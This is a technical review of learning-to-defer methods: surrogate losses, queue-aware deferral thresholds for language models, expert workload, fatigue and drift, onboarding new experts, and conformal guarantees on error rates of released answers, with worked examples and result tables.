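A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source of advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can give the wrong answer however much data there is. Suppose the first expert's penalty is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without advice. But with exponential losses, the surrogate scores each expert by 2√(*uv*), where *u* and *v* are the two penalties and a lower score is better. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second because of the first's high penalty with advice, an option it would never have used.

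Their alternative starts from a reference expert whose decision without advice is available for every training case. For each other combination of expert and source, the system learns one error rate for when the reference is right and another for when it is wrong. If these are 0.1 and 0.6, and the reference is wrong 20% of the time, the overall error rate is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20.

The system adds the known fees and picks the combination with the lowest total cost. Cases with missing advice still improve the estimate for the reference. For tasks where an error costs 1, the main theorem bounds the extra cost by √(max{*N*, 2/*α*} × extra surrogate loss), where *N* is the number of combinations and *α* is the weight on the reference.

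The new method's measured gains are small. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, three language models could receive passages from four kinds of search. At one level of fees, the average loss from errors and fees was 0.576 with the new method and 0.584 with a softmax surrogate over all combinations. On fraud detection, the figures were 0.253 and 0.258. Buying one source for each of many training cases usually worked better than buying every source for a few, although the softmax surrogate did best at the two smallest FEVER budgets.

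### Is a two-step method good enough?

A much simpler alternative to all this theory is to train a classifier in the ordinary way, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and defer when the expert's estimated probability of being right is higher than the classifier's. If both estimates approach the true probabilities, this rule approaches the best possible one. Moderate errors do limited harm. For example, if each estimate is within 3 percentage points of the true accuracy, the rule can pick the worse option only when the two accuracies are within 6 points of each other, so a wrong choice lowers accuracy by at most 6 points.

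*Who Should Predict?* compared this two-step method with a tuned version of its own loss and with a system that ignores the expert and defers when the classifier's confidence is low. Six of its 12 results appear below.

| Task | Joint training | Two steps | Classifier's confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, nearly perfect linear pair exists | 97.9% | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, expert perfect on five classes and guessing on five | 79.5% | 62.1% | 74.7% |
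| CIFAR-10H photographs, human labels | 96.9% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Hate speech | 92.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| Collapsed lung on X-ray | 97.6% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Airspace opacity on X-ray | 91.3% | 90.5% | 89.9% |

On the nine tasks with real human decisions, joint training beat the two-step method on six, but its average advantage was only 0.3 points. The system that ignored the expert beat joint training on five of the nine. The paper recommends trying the two-step method first. The choice of surrogate loss also matters little on such data. In the 2024 experiments by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, the six losses compared were within 0.9 points of one another on each of three datasets, with only three runs per loss.

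In the table, joint training was clearly better only in the first two rows, where the model was weak and the expert's strengths were uneven, so specialising helped. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) gave the first theoretical analysis of the benefit of joint training. It also introduced ways to choose which cases to show the expert, so that training needs fewer expert decisions.

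The two-step method seems the better default for large pretrained models, which customers usually can't retrain. It also lets customers update the estimate of an expert's accuracy separately if that accuracy changes. The results with several experts support this choice, since the most stable method in those tests also estimates each accuracy separately and compares them. Surrogate theory remains useful because it can identify methods that fail even with unlimited data, such as the product loss for advice.

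### Precise questions that remain

No existing loss for several experts combines both consistency properties with reliable training. The linear loss has both properties but can collapse. Separate estimates train well but lack realizable H-consistency, as the four groups of photographs show. A classifier trained without regard to the expert would learn "cat" from group 1, because that group is larger than group 3, and would again have to guess in group 3. Researchers could settle whether such a loss is possible by finding one or by proving that none exists.

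*Who Should Predict?* lists two further problems: extending the guarantee for limited classes to problems where no candidate pair is perfect, and finding conditions under which a non-convex surrogate can be minimised efficiently. In simulated linear problems, ordinary training reached zero training error, even though the hardness theorem rules out a method that is fast in every case. Real data may have some feature that makes the problem easy, but nobody has identified one.

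Ranking and structured outputs need new surrogate losses. Ten search results can appear in 3,628,800 orders, too many for a network to have one output per order plus one for "defer". Montreuil and colleagues note that consistency bounds already exist for ranking and structured prediction without deferral, and Cortes and colleagues say their cost-sensitive losses could improve structured prediction. For ranking, the next step would be a loss that compares pairs of results, with a proof that minimising it gives the best rule for when to hand the whole list to an expert. Letting the expert reorder only part of the list is harder, because moving one result changes the positions of others.

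## How should a system defer when expert time is scarce?

The deferral rules so far apply the same penalty to every consultation, whether the expert is idle or has 40 cases waiting. That is reasonable for an expert model that can run in many copies at once, but wrong for a team of people, because each case that joins their queue delays the next. Suppose a reviewer takes 10 minutes per case and has just started on the first of six. A seventh case will wait an hour, and every case that arrives before the queue next empties will wait 10 minutes longer because of it, whereas a case that reaches an idle reviewer may not delay any others.

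Queues are hard to avoid at scale. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. If the system applies a fixed penalty for deferring, a low penalty lets the queue grow when the platform is busy, and a high one leaves reviewers idle at quiet times while the system decides doubtful cases itself.

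### A threshold that moves with the queue

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues replace the fixed fee with one that depends on the backlog. Time runs in rounds. When a question arrives, a language model answers it with some level of confidence, and the system either releases the answer or sends the question to the experts' queue. The cost of each round is

*wB* + *fA* + *e*(1 − *A*)(1 − *Y*)

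where *B* is the number of cases waiting, *A* is 1 if the system defers, and *Y* is 1 if the model's answer is right. The operator knows all three prices: *w* for keeping one case waiting for one round, *f* for a review and *e* for releasing a wrong answer.

Let *M*(*b*) be the full cost of adding a case when *b* are already waiting. It includes the review fee and everything the extra case does to later rounds, such as making other cases wait or forcing the system to answer questions that it would otherwise have deferred. Chow's rule then applies with *M*(*b*) in place of the fixed fee. If the model is right with probability *h*, the best policy defers when

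*h* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*e*.

Saketos and colleagues prove that *M*(*b*) never falls as the queue grows, so the threshold never rises.

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. If adding a case to the expert queue carries a penalty of 0.15 when the queue is empty, the system should defer when its confidence is below 85%. If that penalty rises to 0.40 when the queue is long, the system should defer only below 60%. It should therefore send an answer with 70% confidence to an expert when the queue is empty, but straight to the user when the queue is long.

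Working out *M*(*b*) means reasoning backwards from the last round, where the sum is simple because no more cases will arrive. In the main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and a round of waiting 0.03, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. In the last round, then,

*M*(*b*) = 0.25 + 0.03 × (*b* + 0.65)/0.35,

which gives a threshold of 69% for an empty queue, 35% with four cases waiting and 9% with seven. The system never uses a threshold above 69%, because earlier in the run a deferral can also hold up later cases.

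### Learning only from reviewed cases

At the start, *h* is unknown, and the system can learn it only through the experts. The system gets no feedback on whether the answers it releases are right, and it gets feedback on a deferred case only after an expert has reached it. Learning therefore uses the same expert time that the system is meant to save.

Using the observed accuracy directly is risky. Suppose the model is right half the time at some confidence level, but it happens to be right on the first three cases that experts review, which has a one in eight chance. The system then estimates an accuracy of 100%, stops deferring at that level and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate.

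Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate. After *n* reviews at a given level, their algorithm, KL-PBD, uses the lowest accuracy *h* that satisfies

*n* × kl(observed accuracy, *h*) ≤ log *T* + log log *T*

where *T* is the number of rounds and kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly *h* would explain the observed accuracy. With 100,000 rounds, the right-hand side is about 14. Three right answers out of three then give an estimate of only 1%, so the system keeps deferring. It would take 86 right answers in a row to reach a threshold of 85%, but only 28 to reach 60%, so a long queue also reduces the evidence that the system needs before it answers.

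Pessimism about the model's performance on later questions raises the value the system assigns to keeping places in the queue free for them, so it may answer a case that it should have deferred. The proofs have to show that such mistakes stay limited.

They do so by bounding the *regret*, which is the total extra cost compared with a policy that knows every accuracy from the start and faces the same queue. With *K* confidence levels, the regret is at most of order

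(*K* log *T*)/*γ*

if every level's accuracy is at least *γ* away from the thresholds. Without that condition, it is at most of order √(*KT*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as many questions then roughly double the total extra cost, so the extra cost per question halves. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do much better in general.

### Tests on mathematics and medical questions

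The tests used GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical entrance exams). The confidence score was the agreement among 20 answers from a small open model. The table gives the regret of Qwen3-4B after 100,000 questions, averaged over 100 runs. Each error counts as a loss of 1, so a regret of 100 equals the loss from 100 additional wrong answers.

| Rule | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
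|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Observed accuracy, no pessimism | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement used as the accuracy, no learning | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-PBD+ with a fixed fee | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

The method in the last row uses the same estimates as KL-PBD+ but ignores the queue until it is full. Ignoring the queue does little harm on GSM8K, because the model is right about 95% of the time and the queue is almost always empty. In a separate test on 50,000 medical questions, the fixed fee did exactly as well as the moving one when experts finished every case immediately, but it had more than 200 times the regret of the moving fee when experts had a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round.

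Learning the accuracies helped most on the medical questions, where agreement among answers was a weak sign of correctness. Even when all 20 answers matched, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. But on NuminaMath, the rule that did no learning beat KL-PBD, the version that the regret bounds cover. The rule without pessimism depended heavily on chance. Its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs with another small model on NuminaMath, and the runs that deferred least tended to do worst.

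The theory assumes that experts are always right, and the tests used the datasets' answer keys in place of experts. If a real reviewer is right only 90% of the time, a deferred case still has a 10% chance of error, so the threshold for an empty queue in the earlier example should fall from 85% to 75%. The reviewer's mistakes would also make the model look less accurate than it is. If the model is right on 80% of cases and the two err independently, they will agree on only 72% to 74%, so the system would defer more when it should defer less.

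### A fixed workload for each expert

Some teams clear their cases every day and are limited by how many each person can handle. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves and colleagues give each expert a set number of cases per batch and search for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions.

Suppose two reviewers each have time for one case. Ana is 95% likely to be right on the first case and 90% on the second, while Ben is 90% likely to be right on the first and 60% on the second. Giving the first case to Ana, its best reviewer, leaves Ben with the second, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. Swapping them gives 1.80. The method uses workload limits only when it assigns cases, so a manager can change them when someone is on leave without retraining anything. But it needs the whole batch before it can assign any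 case, which is awkward if a customer is waiting at a till.

Alves and colleagues also allow the two kinds of error to have different costs. They tested their method on synthetic bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main setting, accepting a fraudulent application cost 1 and rejecting an honest one cost 0.057. On the smaller of two sets of flagged applications, the method's average cost per 100 applications was 3.4, compared with 4.0 for random assignment and 3.6 for an earlier method that moved on to the next-best analyst when the best was full. When wrongful rejections cost a fifth as much as in the main setting, the new method's average cost was 0.79 and random assignment's was 0.80. In that setting, the new method's predictions of which decisions the analysts would get right were worse than chance.

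### Choosing what to review next

Lykouris and Weng let the system choose which waiting post reviewers see next, as well as whether to leave each new post up and whether to request a review of it. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it, so the total harm already reflects the delay, and the operator doesn't have to set a separate penalty for it.

Let *r* be the expected loss per period if the system relies on its own decision, and *ℓ* the number of periods in which people will see the post. The system requests a review if

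*βrℓ* ≥ *Q*,

where *Q* is the number of similar posts already waiting and *β* sets how much delay the system will accept. The length of the queue thus acts as a price.

This can favour different posts from the usual practice, which is to review those whose average harm is near zero. Suppose every post of one type has a harm of 0.1. The average is close to zero, but removing them all is always right, so *r* is 0. In another type, three quarters of posts have a harm of −1, which makes them worth keeping, and a quarter have a harm of +1. The average is −0.5, which is further from zero, but leaving them all up has an expected loss of 0.25 per period, so reviewing this type is more useful.

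When the system has to learn these values, favouring review for uncertain posts isn't enough. In one simulation, 95% of the posts of one type were harmful, but the system always chose posts of another type because their queue was longer. It never reviewed a post of the first type, so it never learned to remove them. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by adding a separate queue for posts whose labels would settle how to treat their type. It holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post first. Saketos and colleagues don't need such a queue because their system never changes the model's answers, whereas in Lykouris and Weng's system a review also teaches the system what to do with posts that nobody will check.

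Lykouris and Weng also assume that reviewers make no mistakes. Alves and colleagues model reviewers' mistakes but not the time cases wait for review. A fraud team whose analysts make mistakes and work from a live queue would need to combine the two approaches. This would be difficult because the system would have to learn from labels that are both late and unreliable.

### Paying for expert answers during training

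Experts also cost money during training. In standard training, every expert decides every case, so ten experts and 10,000 cases require 100,000 decisions. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that pays for at most one expert decision per case.

One method keeps a set of candidate deferral rules and discards those that do clearly worse than the best. For each case, it picks one expert at random and compares the remaining rules' losses for choosing that expert. The largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the probability of requesting the expert's decision, so the method requests nothing when the losses are all equal. To keep the averages unbiased, it weights each decision it obtains by 1 divided by the overall probability of picking that expert and requesting the decision. With ten experts and a 50% chance of a request once an expert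 is picked, that probability is 5% and the weight is 20.

If some candidate has almost no loss, the expected number of purchases grows roughly as √*T*, where *T* is now the number of training cases. A refined analysis reduces this to log *T*. Standard training needs *T* times as many purchases as there are experts. The result assumes that at least one expert is right on every case.

On ten public datasets with simulated experts, DeSalvo and colleagues' method was about as accurate as standard training. With two experts, it requested 35% to 40% of the expert decisions. But the method requests at most one decision per case, which already limits the share to 50% with two experts and to under 4% with the 26 experts in the largest test. Most of the saving therefore comes from this limit rather than from choosing carefully which decisions to request. DeSalvo and colleagues compared their method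 only with requesting every decision. Requesting one random expert's decision per case would have been a more informative baseline.

### Where do the costs come from?

All of this mathematics takes the costs as given, and none of these four studies measured them in a working organisation. Saketos and colleagues chose their own costs, DeSalvo and colleagues set the cost of every error to 1, and Lykouris and Weng used made-up levels of harm in their simulations. Alves and colleagues derived their cost ratio from a benchmark's target of catching as much fraud as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applicants. That target may not reflect what a missed fraud or a wrongly flagged applicant costs a bank.

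How much a wrong estimate of the waiting cost matters depends on how wrong it is. Saketos and colleagues ran KL-PBD on simulated data with five different waiting costs, and their published averages allow a rough estimate of the cost to an operator of assuming the wrong one. The last column below uses a true waiting cost of 0.05, a review cost of 0.25 and an error cost of 2.

| Assumed waiting cost | Average queue | Cases deferred | Accuracy, counting deferred cases as right | True cost per question |
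|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2.84 | 50% | 91% | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 2.11 | 49% | 91% | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 1.04 | 45% | 89% | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 44% | 89% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 23% | 81% | 0.45 |

In this simulation, a rough estimate of the waiting cost may be good enough. Assuming twice the true value makes almost no difference to the total, and being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction adds a little under 20%. Larger errors add more, especially underestimates. If the true waiting cost is 0.5 and the operator assumes 0.005, the total roughly triples, from 0.55 to 1.72. The opposite error raises it by 40%. An operator who knew only that the true value was between 0.005 and 0.5 could assume 0.1, which would add 9% if the true value were 0.005 and 30% if it were 0.5.

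People may also disagree about the costs. A bank that rejects an honest applicant loses a customer, but the applicant may be left without an account. If a wrongful rejection costs *λ* times as much as a missed fraud, rejecting is cheaper when the probability of fraud exceeds *λ*/(1 + *λ*). This threshold is 5% at Alves and colleagues' main ratio and 22% at their highest. An applicant with a 10% chance of being fraudulent is therefore rejected at the main ratio and accepted at the highest, and a better model would not settle which ratio is right. The bank and its regulator could apply both ratios to past applications and discuss only the cases where the decision changes.

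Deferral can also be unfair to the analysts. Alves and colleagues warn that a system might send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest giving every analyst some random cases so that managers can compare them fairly.

The cost of an error can also vary by case. With *M*(*b*) at 0.40, the threshold is 60% for an error that costs 1 and 90% for one that costs 4, and an error that costs less than 0.40 is never worth a review. The formula still works if the system knows the possible loss, such as the amount of a bank transfer. The order of review then matters too, because a £50,000 transfer shouldn't wait behind an equally doubtful £20 one.

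Review time varies as well, and the cases that a model defers may be the slow ones. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses a queueing model to show that AI can reduce the average human time per task and still make tasks wait longer. This can happen, for example, when task times become more variable. Suppose tasks reach one worker at random, every 12.5 minutes on average, and each takes 10 minutes. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 minutes. Now suppose AI cuts 90% of tasks to 4 minutes, but the other 10% take an hour because someone has to redo the work. The average task time falls to 9.6 minutes, but the average wait rises to about 65 minutes.

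An organisation that can't price waiting could limit the workload directly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes plotting daily workload against missed defects, wrong approvals and later reversals, then setting the limit below the point where errors start to rise. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) allows a minimum workload as well as a maximum. A limit still implies a price. If 100 cases a day would benefit from review and the team can take 30, some fee per review would cut the number worth sending to 30. If that fee is £12 and another reviewer could handle cases for £5 each, the organisation should probably hire that reviewer.

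Many organisations already have some of the data needed to estimate these costs. Time stamps show how long cases wait and how long reviews take, and refunds and successful appeals give a partial estimate of the cost of errors. Sending reviewers a random sample of the model's released answers would show how often it is wrong when nobody checks. The effect of waiting is harder to isolate, because busy days differ from quiet ones in other ways. For cases that aren't urgent, an organisation could randomise the order of review and count how many customers complain or leave at each length of wait.

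## What if experts change, or are new to the system?

Standard training methods learn one fixed estimate of how often each expert is right on each kind of case. That estimate becomes inaccurate when an expert tires during a shift. It also doesn't help the system decide what to do when an expert is away, or when a new one joins with no record of past decisions.

### Experts whose accuracy drifts

Mou and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. At those rates, 1,000 healthy women would get about 173 false alarms from early readings and 283 from late ones.

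Some people change less than this. In CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 small photographs. Only 18 of them lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between their first 100 photographs and their second 100, and nine of those had failed the dataset's attention checks.

When an expert's accuracy changes, the best deferral rule still compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's chance at the time of the case. Suppose the model is 88% likely to be right about an X-ray, and the radiologist is 93% likely at nine o'clock and 84% likely at noon. The system should defer the X-ray at nine but answer at noon. If the radiologist's chance fell only from 99% to 90%, the system should defer both times, so tracking drift helps only if the expert's accuracy crosses the model's.

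Mou and colleagues tested two ways to learn this rule. The simpler one has a separate "defer" output for each time step, such as each hour of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which processes cases in order and carries a summary forward. With each case, the network also receives whether the expert was right the last time the result was known. During training it gets a new result for every case, but in use it gets one only for deferred cases and repeats the last known result in between.

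The main tests used simulated experts. For CIFAR-10, these followed the accuracy curves of three of the 18 crowd workers. The chest X-rays came from the CheXpert dataset, and the figures for them are the chance that an X-ray with a condition gets a higher score than one without it. The other figures are accuracy.

| Test | Fixed rule | One "defer" output per time step | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
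| CIFAR-10, worker who collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worker with a temporary lapse | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, worker who warms up, then declines | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CheXpert, general radiology | 0.792 | 0.837 | 0.836 |
| CheXpert, emergency department | 0.774 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| Hate speech, steady decline | 90.7% | 91.6% | 92.1% |
| Hate speech, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
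| Hate speech, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The gains on photographs persisted when the researchers replayed the three workers' real answers. The recurrent network beat the fixed rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from zero with only 200 answers.

The X-ray results are weaker evidence. The simulated drift in expert accuracy is based on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose first drafts resembled the final reports less and less as the day went on. When Mou and colleagues rescaled this curve to the accuracy of real CheXpert radiologists, the drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they amplified it until the simulated expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. With the original drift, a fixed deferral rule might have done as well.

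Most of the network's advantage came from knowing the time. It lost at most 0.36 points on CIFAR-10 without any results from the expert, because the test expert followed the same curve as in training. Results mattered more when the expert changed unexpectedly. During a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy, they added 0.58, 0.39 and 0.20 points for the three workers.

The network also had trouble when sessions ran longer than in training. For one worker, it did 1.6 points worse than the fixed rule when the expert's accuracy was 10 points below its last trained level. The simpler method kept using its last "defer" output and beat the fixed rule in every such test. A clinic whose radiologists follow a regular daily pattern could reasonably start with the simpler method.

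### Fatigue from workload

In these simulations, a radiologist's accuracy at a given time does not depend on how many cases the system has already sent her. FALCON, the method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, makes accuracy vary with that number. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 cases, accuracy climbs from 90% to 100% over the first 10 deferred cases, drops to 85% by the 75th and then approaches 70%.

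Each deferral now affects later ones, so comparing the model and the expert case by case no longer gives the best result. Suppose a fresh expert is right 90% of the time, but only 75% after handling one case. Two cases arrive, and the model is 80% likely to be right on the first and 55% on the second. The expert is better than the model both times, so a case-by-case rule defers both, for an expected 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65 right decisions. Giving the first case to the model and the second to the still-fresh expert raises this to 0.80 + 0.90 = 1.70.

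FALCON learns to plan ahead by reinforcement learning. It receives a reward for every right decision and a penalty that grows during training if it defers more or less often than the operator wants. On four image datasets, it was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage. But the simulated experts tired along the kind of curve that FALCON assumes, while the earlier methods assume that experts don't tire.

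FALCON counts the expert's cases but doesn't check the results, so it can't detect that someone slept badly. It also assumes that experts don't recover within a session, but the trainee radiologists' reports partly recovered around midday. A recurrent network could take both the number of cases and the expert's recent results as inputs and learn how much each matters.

### Experts who come and go

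A hospital's specialists work different shifts, and a model on a remote server may be offline. The method of Dang and colleagues handles a changing pool by working in rounds:

1. The system receives a case and a list of the experts available.
2. It chooses a label itself or picks one of those experts.
3. It learns whether that choice was right and, if it consulted an expert, what the consultation cost.

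If the system chooses a wrong label, it usually doesn't learn the right one. It also learns nothing about the experts it didn't consult. The system scores every label and expert for each case and normally picks the highest-scoring option available. An absent expert's score doesn't affect the decision, and the expert can rejoin later without the system being retrained.

Sometimes the system picks an option at random instead, to learn about options it would otherwise ignore. The probability of a random choice in round *t* is 1/*t*^(1/3), capped at one half. This is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000. Over a million rounds, the system makes about 15,000 random choices.

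The main theorem shows that regret, measured against the best single linear rule chosen in hindsight, grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds. With eight times as many rounds, the bound on total regret is four times as high, so the bound per round halves.

The bound improves to √*T* if one option is almost certain to be right on every case and all the others are almost certain to be wrong or expensive. A team of competent people rarely meets this condition, since two experts who are both right about a case violate it.

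The theorem allows experts to drift only if the inputs reflect any drift that matters, because it assumes that one rule minimises the training loss in every round. For example, a rule can account for an expert's tiredness in the afternoon if the inputs include the time of day. If an expert gets worse for a reason that the inputs don't reflect, no single rule is best both before and after the change, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

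In a test on 100,000 news stories, three simulated experts each knew two of four topics and guessed on the others. Their specialities and availability changed during the test. The experts the system consulted were still right most of the time, but the system used a different update method from the one in the theorem and made more of its choices at random.

### Experts with no record

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) describes a deferral rule that can adapt to a new person without retraining. The rule takes in the case and a *context set*, a small sample of that person's decisions. It is trained on many experts, so it has to learn how to judge a person from the context set rather than memorise each expert's strengths. It also gives more weight to examples that resemble the current case. If a new dermatologist has misjudged two moles, those mistakes count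 for more when the next photograph shows a mole.

This can go wrong if the new person is unlike anyone in the training group. Suppose every training expert who was good with moles was bad with rashes. The rule may learn to treat skill with moles as a sign of weakness with rashes, and then underrate a dermatologist who is good with both.

*Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026) attributes this to methods that keep each class in a fixed position in the rule's input. Its alternative estimates the new person's skill on each class from the context set, but hides the class names from the rule. The rule instead receives figures such as the model's confidence in its top label and the person's skill on that label. If those figures are 70% and 90%, the rule makes the same decision whether the label is "mole" or "rash".

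The skill estimates also allow for small samples. A simple way to do this is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one. Three right answers out of three then give an estimate of 80%, and 30 out of 30 give 97%. In tests on medical images, and on everyday photographs labelled by real annotators, the method adapted to new experts better than earlier methods and used fewer annotations.

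However, a few examples can't cover many classes. In the FALCON experiments, an earlier method that estimated skill class by class did worse than its rivals on a dataset with 100 classes. With only a few classes, an organisation could build a context set by giving each new analyst a few dozen old cases with known outcomes before their first shift.

### Filling in missing decisions

Even long-serving experts leave some training cases without a recorded decision. Hemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, fill these gaps in three stages. They first train a network on the correct labels to extract useful features from each case. They then train a model of the expert on those features and the few recorded decisions. Finally, they use this model's predictions in place of the missing decisions.

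If a system is trained on predicted expert decisions as though they were real, a wrong prediction counts as much as a real decision. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) avoids this by estimating how likely each possible decision is, retraining the system with those probabilities as weights, and repeating the two steps. The method also lets the operator control how the work is shared among experts.

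*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need a learned deferral rule. The method uses the model's output to list the plausible labels for each case, and sends ambiguous cases to the expert who was best at telling those labels apart in a small set of past decisions. When data was scarce, it matched or beat learned rules while using up to 91.3% fewer expert annotations.

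All three methods face the same difficulty as Leitão and colleagues' fraud team, whose records include only the cases that the system selected for them.

### Experts the system has stopped consulting

That selection also hides improvement. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time, and an analyst who used to be right 70% of the time now reaches 95% after training. A system that relies on the old figure sends her no cases, so it gets no evidence that the figure is outdated. It loses 10 percentage points of accuracy on the cases she could have taken. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this problem and suggest occasionally deferring just to gather results.

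Such checks can have little effect on overall accuracy. If the system sends her a random 2% of cases, she will decide about 20 of the first 1,000. The system could start deferring to her again if she gets at least 18 of those right. She would pass about 92% of the time at her new accuracy, and only 4% at her old one. If she hasn't improved, the checks lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points, which is 2% of the 15-point gap between her and the model.

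*To Defer or Not to Defer?* proves that some checking is unavoidable even when nothing changes, because the model's accuracy is unknown and can be measured only by sending cases to experts. Any algorithm that performs well across all such problems must keep requesting reviews at confidence levels where the model should answer by itself. Otherwise it couldn't rule out that the model's accuracy at those levels is slightly below the threshold for answering alone. The number of reviews needed grows with log *T*, where *T* is the number of questions, so going from 100,000 questions to 10 million raises it by only about 40%.

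That slow growth depends on accuracies staying fixed. If an analyst can improve at any time, old checks go out of date and the system needs new ones at a steady rate, but the schedule in Dang and colleagues' theorem checks less and less often. After a million rounds with four labels and three experts, each expert gets a random case about once in 700 rounds, so checking one expert 20 times would take about 14,000 rounds. An operator who expects people to change should set a minimum rate of random checks, even though this gives up the theorem's guarantee that the extra cost per case shrinks towards zero.

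### Data for a proper test

To test these methods on real drift, researchers would need records of the same experts over many working days. Each record should include the case, the time, the expert's decision and an independently established correct answer. It should also show how many cases the expert had already handled that day, including work outside the system, and when they took breaks. If the system chose who got the case, the record should include the probability of that choice so that researchers can correct for the selection.

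A random share of cases should go to every expert on duty, whatever the system would have done. Those decisions would show whether an expert who rarely receives cases had improved. Varying workloads at random would also help separate the effect of the hour from the effect of the number of cases, which normally rises with the hour.

Mou and colleagues found no existing dataset with an expert's answer for every training case over time. CIFAR-10H comes closest among the public datasets they used. It records the order of each person's answers and how long each one took, and the correct labels are known. But each person labeled only 200 images, too few to show recovery overnight or improvement over months. CheXpert and the hate-speech dataset don't follow individual experts over time.

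Hospitals that keep both trainees' draft reports and the corrected versions already have part of what researchers need. Mou and colleagues took their radiology curves from published charts of such data. Releasing the underlying records would be delicate, because an employer could also use a log of when radiologists make mistakes to decide whom to dismiss.

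## Do error guarantees hold for new data and for every group?

A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions may want to promise that fewer than 1% of the released answers are wrong. Suppose it fixes a confidence threshold, runs the system on past questions and checks 300 answers that pass. If none is wrong, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%, because the chance of 300 right answers in a row is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, at an error rate of exactly 1%, and smaller at any higher rate.

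Even a few errors weaken the guarantee. With 3 errors among the 300, the observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%. This limit, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the true error rate at which 3 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time.

The guarantee holds only if the company fixed the threshold before looking at the 300 answers and new questions come from the same source as the old ones.

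### Choosing the threshold from data

Nobody knows a good threshold in advance. A company that tries 100 thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes has 100 chances to be misled by luck. One remedy is to divide the 5% allowance among the thresholds, but then each needs 757 error-free answers to show a risk below 1%, instead of 299. Another remedy, used in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), needs fewer answers. It tests the thresholds from strictest to most permissive and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the whole allowance, because the procedure can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one it meets passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

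Skipping the correction may let the risk exceed its target more often than the stated confidence level allows. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a target risk of 10% with 95% confidence, tested 100 thresholds and kept the most permissive one that passed. On school science questions, the measured risk exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, even though the calibration and test questions came from the same pool. The researchers attribute this to the small calibration sets. The uncorrected search is another likely cause, and chance variation in the test sets probably added some violations.

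*Conformal* methods build the choice of threshold into the guarantee. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, take *n* calibration questions with known answers and choose the lowest threshold at which

(released errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the target. With 999 questions and a target of 5%, the threshold may release up to 49 errors. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next question as though the system will get it wrong. The proof needs *exchangeability*, which means that the next question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. It also needs the number of released errors never to rise when the threshold does.

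This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of *all* questions, including those on which the system abstains. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a 5% limit allows up to 25% of its answers to be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through too many errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability, but these need a safety margin that shrinks as 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*.

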